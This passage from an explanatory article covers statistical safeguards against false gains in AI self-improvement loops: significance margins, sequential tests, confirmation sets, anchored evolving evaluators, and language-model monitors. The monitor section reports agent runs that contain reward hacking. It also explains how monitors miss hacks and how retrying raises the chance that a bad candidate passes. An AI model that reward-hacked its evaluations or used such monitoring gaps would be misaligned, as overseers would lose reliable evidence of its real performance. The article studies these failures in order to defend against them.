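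Gains from mismatched conditions are also accepted if the hidden rows share the mismatch. Large false gains are the most likely to exceed a required margin. A faulty kernel with a reported 50x speed-up would pass any margin that a correct kernel could pass.

### How large a gain to require

A loop also needs a rule for which changes to accept. Suppose a candidate and the current best are equally good, and exactly one of them is right on 100 of 1,000 items. Each is equally likely to be right on any of those 100 items, so the difference in correct answers has a standard deviation of √100, or 10 items. The difference in accuracy therefore has a standard error of 1 percentage point, and the candidate will score higher 46% of the time despite being no better.

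To keep the chance of any false acceptance over 100 candidates near 5%, the loop can allow each candidate a 0.05% chance (5% divided by 100). A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 3.29 standard errors with that probability, so the loop should require a gain of about 3.3 points, which means the candidate has to win at least 67 of the 100 disagreements.

This rule discards most small improvements. A change that truly adds 1 point has only about a 1% chance of passing, and even one that adds 3 points fails more often than not. The standard error with n items is √(0.1/n), so for an observed gain of 1 point to reach the bar, the test needs

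n = 3.29² × 0.1 / 0.01² ≈ 10,800 items.

At that size, a true 1-point gain still passes only half the time, because the measured gain is as likely to fall below 1 point as above it. Raising the chance of passing to 80% takes about 17,000 items.

The calculation also assumes that the candidates don't depend on the test results. If the loop receives only a pass or fail for each candidate, this holds until the first acceptance, because every result so far has been a fail. After that, the next candidate may depend on which candidate passed. With 100 candidates, there are 4,950 possible comparisons after exactly one acceptance. If half of the 5% is allotted to those comparisons, the bar for a second acceptance rises to about 4.4 points.

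*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) develops this idea into a method called REUSE, which divides one error budget among all the comparisons that could arise under every possible history of decisions. The agent proposing changes learns only whether each change was accepted, because revealing exact scores would create far too many possible histories for this division to work.

Testing every candidate on every item is often unnecessary. *PACE* (2026) describes the usual rule of accepting any gain as a series of uncorrected significance tests, and replaces it with a test that remains valid however often the loop checks the results. Such a test works like a bet. The stake starts at 1, grows by 20% whenever the candidate wins a disagreement with the current best, and shrinks by 20% whenever the candidate loses one. If the candidate is no better than the current best, the stake doesn't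 grow on average and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the candidate wins 80% of disagreements, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 30 of them.

According to *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026), PACE controls the error only within a single round. With a 5% limit per round, 100 rounds of useless changes could still produce up to five false acceptances on average. An alternative is to limit the expected share of acceptances that are false, which is generally less strict than limiting the chance of any false acceptance. This makes sense when accepting a useless change does little harm and missing a real improvement does a lot.

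### A locked evaluator with ten tasks

Many loops have far fewer than 1,000 items because each item takes a long time to score. In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) built a tool that tells a coding agent which existing tests its changes might break. They then improved the tool with a loop modelled on Karpathy's. Claude Code made one change at a time, and the evaluator counted how many software-repair tasks a small language model solved with the new version. The evaluation script was read-only, and a checksum would have revealed any edit to it.

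Each evaluation used between 5 and 25 tasks, and the reported run used ten. With ten tasks, each one moved the score by 10 points, and a score of 50% had a standard error of about 16 points. The loop kept any change that didn't lower the score. If two versions each have a 50% chance of solving each task, independently of each other, the second will score higher 41% of the time and tie 18% of the time, so a useless change would have a 59% chance of being kept. The checksum doesn't prevent this, because a lucky run's score is still calculated correctly. The recitation study's rules about hidden answers and isolated runs don't prevent it either.

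Over 15 iterations, the share of tasks solved reportedly rose from 12% to 60%. The 12% can't come from the ten tasks used for the later scores, because every score on ten tasks is a multiple of 10%. It would fit three tasks solved out of 25, so the two figures probably come from different sets, and the second set may have been easier. The biggest increase, to 50%, came from cutting the tool's instructions from 107 lines to 20. That increase is too large to be luck if the two sets were equally hard. The only later increase, from 50% to 60%, amounts to one more task solved.

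Alonso and colleagues acknowledge that the loop might have overfitted, but cite a test on 25 other tasks as evidence that its changes generalised. The model solved eight of these tasks with the improved tool and six without any tool. It solved four tasks only with the tool and two only without it. This is weak evidence, because a useless tool would do at least that well about a third of the time. The test also didn't include the tool as it was before the loop, so it can't show what the loop added.

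### Retesting the best candidates

A loop can save its most expensive tests for the few candidates that look best. The simplest version is a confirmation set that nobody uses until the search has ended. Because only one candidate takes this test, the threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level falls from 3.29 standard errors to 1.64.

Comparing the final version with the original also recovers some of the small gains that a strict acceptance rule would discard. Suppose a lenient loop accepts ten changes, each with a real gain of half a point. Each gain is too small to detect reliably on 1,000 items, but together they add 5 points. If the final version disagrees with the original on 20% of the confirmation items, the standard error is 1.4 points and the gain must exceed 2.3 points to pass. The combined gain will almost certainly pass, though the test won't show which changes helped.

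The confirmation set works only once. Using it to choose among ten equally good finalists brings back the winner's curse, and it becomes a visible set if the team returns to development after a bad result. AIDE²'s private scores don't replace a final test, because its outer loop uses them for selection.

Rerunning a change with a new random seed helps show whether its improvement came from a lucky training run. The Ladder and the reusable holdout don't check this, because they estimate how good a finished model is. With a favourable seed, a training recipe may produce a model that really is better, but it won't produce such a good model next time. Rerunning only the promising changes adds few runs. Suppose 100 useless changes each have a 5% chance of passing the first test. About five will pass, and if each of those has a 5% chance of passing again with a new seed, the loop will accept an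 average of 0.25 useless changes. This takes about 105 runs instead of 100. However, the second test also rejects some useful changes, and one with an 80% chance of passing each test has only a 64% chance of passing both.

The current best version needs fresh runs as well, since its old score was also the highest of many.

Taking a majority vote over repeated calls to a language-model judge can reduce random errors. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) considers a judge that wrongly approves any bad candidate at most a third of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote over 137 calls per candidate would keep the chance of approving any of 100 bad candidates below 5%. If the judge consistently misses a certain kind of flaw, its errors aren't independent, and even a thousand calls could all be wrong.

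Longer runs address mismatched conditions, as in the example where the learning curves crossed at 25 minutes. Testing 100 candidates for five minutes each takes 500 minutes. Running the ten best for another 100 minutes each adds 1,000, whereas running all 100 for that long would take 10,000. A candidate that starts slowly, like version B in that example, may never reach the longer run. Including a few lower-ranked candidates reduces this risk and also tests whether the short score predicts the long one.

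### An evaluator that changes with the agent

The methods so far keep the evaluator fixed, but some tasks have no fixed test. There is no answer key for writing a scientific paper, and a language model that grades papers may be too lenient. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, therefore improve the evaluators along with the agents. Left unchecked, such a loop could raise its scores by choosing easier graders. They prevent this by testing the graders against an outside *anchor*, a fixed set of examples with objective or human labels:

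1. The loop freezes one evaluator for a period and uses it to grade all the agents.
2. Meanwhile, it develops rival evaluators and tests them on the anchor.
3. At the end of the period, a rival replaces the current evaluator only if it does better on the anchor.
4. After a replacement, the loop erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, so that agents don't keep marks from an easier grader.

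To allow for noise, step 3 compares cautious estimates of the success rate rather than raw rates. Each estimate is the 5th percentile of the plausible values given the results so far. An evaluator that is right on 85 of 100 examples gets about 78%, so it is ranked above one that is right on 9 of 10, which gets about 64%.

For coding, the loop added an evolving code reviewer to the usual tests. The resulting agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, compared with 75.0% for an agent from a similar loop with a fixed evaluator. On another coding benchmark, Polyglot, the figures were 71.7% and 69.9%, a difference of only three tasks out of 166.

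Paper writing shows the limits of the anchor. Four model reviewers accepted an average of 40.5% of the papers by the best evolved writer, compared with 21.8% for the fixed-evaluator loop. All four accepted more of the new writer's papers, but their acceptance rates for it ranged from 5% to 86%, so their standards differ widely. No human reviewed the papers. The anchor consists of past acceptance decisions, and a reviewer that predicts those well can still misjudge papers by a writer that the loop has selected for that reviewer's approval.

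Iacob and colleagues address part of this problem by training reviewers to reject AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator loop accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. In their own loop, after replacing a reviewer, they collected the AI-written papers it had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The final reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates and was 80% accurate on the anchor task, somewhat less accurate than the more lenient reviewer. But the method assumes that the collected papers deserved rejection, and there were no outside labels to confirm this.

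### Monitors that read the record

Statistical rules don't show how a candidate got its score, and telling agents to avoid shortcuts had only a weak effect in *BAITBENCH*. A monitor that reads the agent's record could catch some of the remaining shortcuts. Li and colleagues tested eight language models as monitors on their 169 records of research runs, all of which contain reward hacking. The models had to name the commands involved. A typical record has more than a million characters and 264 commands, only one of which is part of a hack.

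Claude Opus 5 did best, with an average F1 score of 64.9 out of 100. On average, it found 73% of the hacking commands in a record, and 70% of the commands it named were correct. Muse Wonder, a model from Meta, scored 61.5, and the other six models scored between 32 and 53. GLM-5.2, which wrote the artificial hacks that make up most of the benchmark, scored lowest.

These figures may understate how well monitors detect hacking, because a monitor that correctly flags a run but identifies the wrong command gets no credit. But the 41 natural hacks may be easier to find than most, because Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to search for them, and the benchmark excludes any that it missed.

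The scores also don't measure how often a monitor would wrongly flag an honest run, because every record contains a hack. The false alarm rate matters when hacks are rare. Suppose 24 runs in 1,000 contain one, about the rate that Anthropic's monitor found among its automated researchers. A monitor that catches 73% of them and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs would raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, and someone would have to check all 67.

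A loop also gives a bad candidate more than one chance to pass. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* calculates that if a check wrongly approves a bad candidate a quarter of the time, independently on each attempt, the candidate has a 58% chance (37/64) of passing at least once in three attempts. Rejecting a flagged run and letting the agent try again therefore protects much less than the catch rate suggests. Recording every attempt and having a person review any candidate that a monitor has flagged before would make repeated attempts less useful.

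### What each safeguard covers

| Safeguard | Source of false gain it reduces | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | Noise and fit to the items | Hides small gains; needs many rows for a useful guarantee | Mismatched conditions, evaluator defects, several accounts |
| Reusable holdout | Fit to the items, and noise in the reported score | Large hidden set, imprecise answers, limited budget | Mismatched conditions, evaluator defects, gains smaller than the threshold |
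| Margin that allows for the number of candidates | Noise | Discards real small gains or needs a much larger test | Mismatched conditions, evaluator defects, and fit if the loop sees more than the decision |
| Confirmation set used once | Noise and fit, in the final result | Data that nobody can use during development | Which changes helped; anything the set shares with the visible data |
| Fresh seeds | Noise from random choices in training or testing | Extra runs; some useful changes fail the second test | Fit to the same items, mismatched conditions, evaluator defects |
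| Larger test | Noise, and some fit | More data and computing time | Mismatched conditions and evaluator defects |
| Longer runs | Mismatched conditions | Far more computing time per candidate | Slow starters that miss the second stage; differences other than length |
| Separate minimums for important groups | Mismatch between the score's weights and the user's | Enough examples from each group | Groups that nobody listed; passing a minimum by luck |
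| Read-only evaluator with a checksum | Evaluator defects that an agent introduces | Little | Defects already in the script, and the other three sources |
| Changing evaluator tied to an anchor | Evaluator defects, especially leniency | Labelled examples and repeated grading | Work unlike the anchor's examples; errors in its labels |
| Model-based monitor | Deliberate use of evaluator defects or of particular test items | Reading long records and checking false alarms | Missed hacks, honest overfitting, lucky scores |
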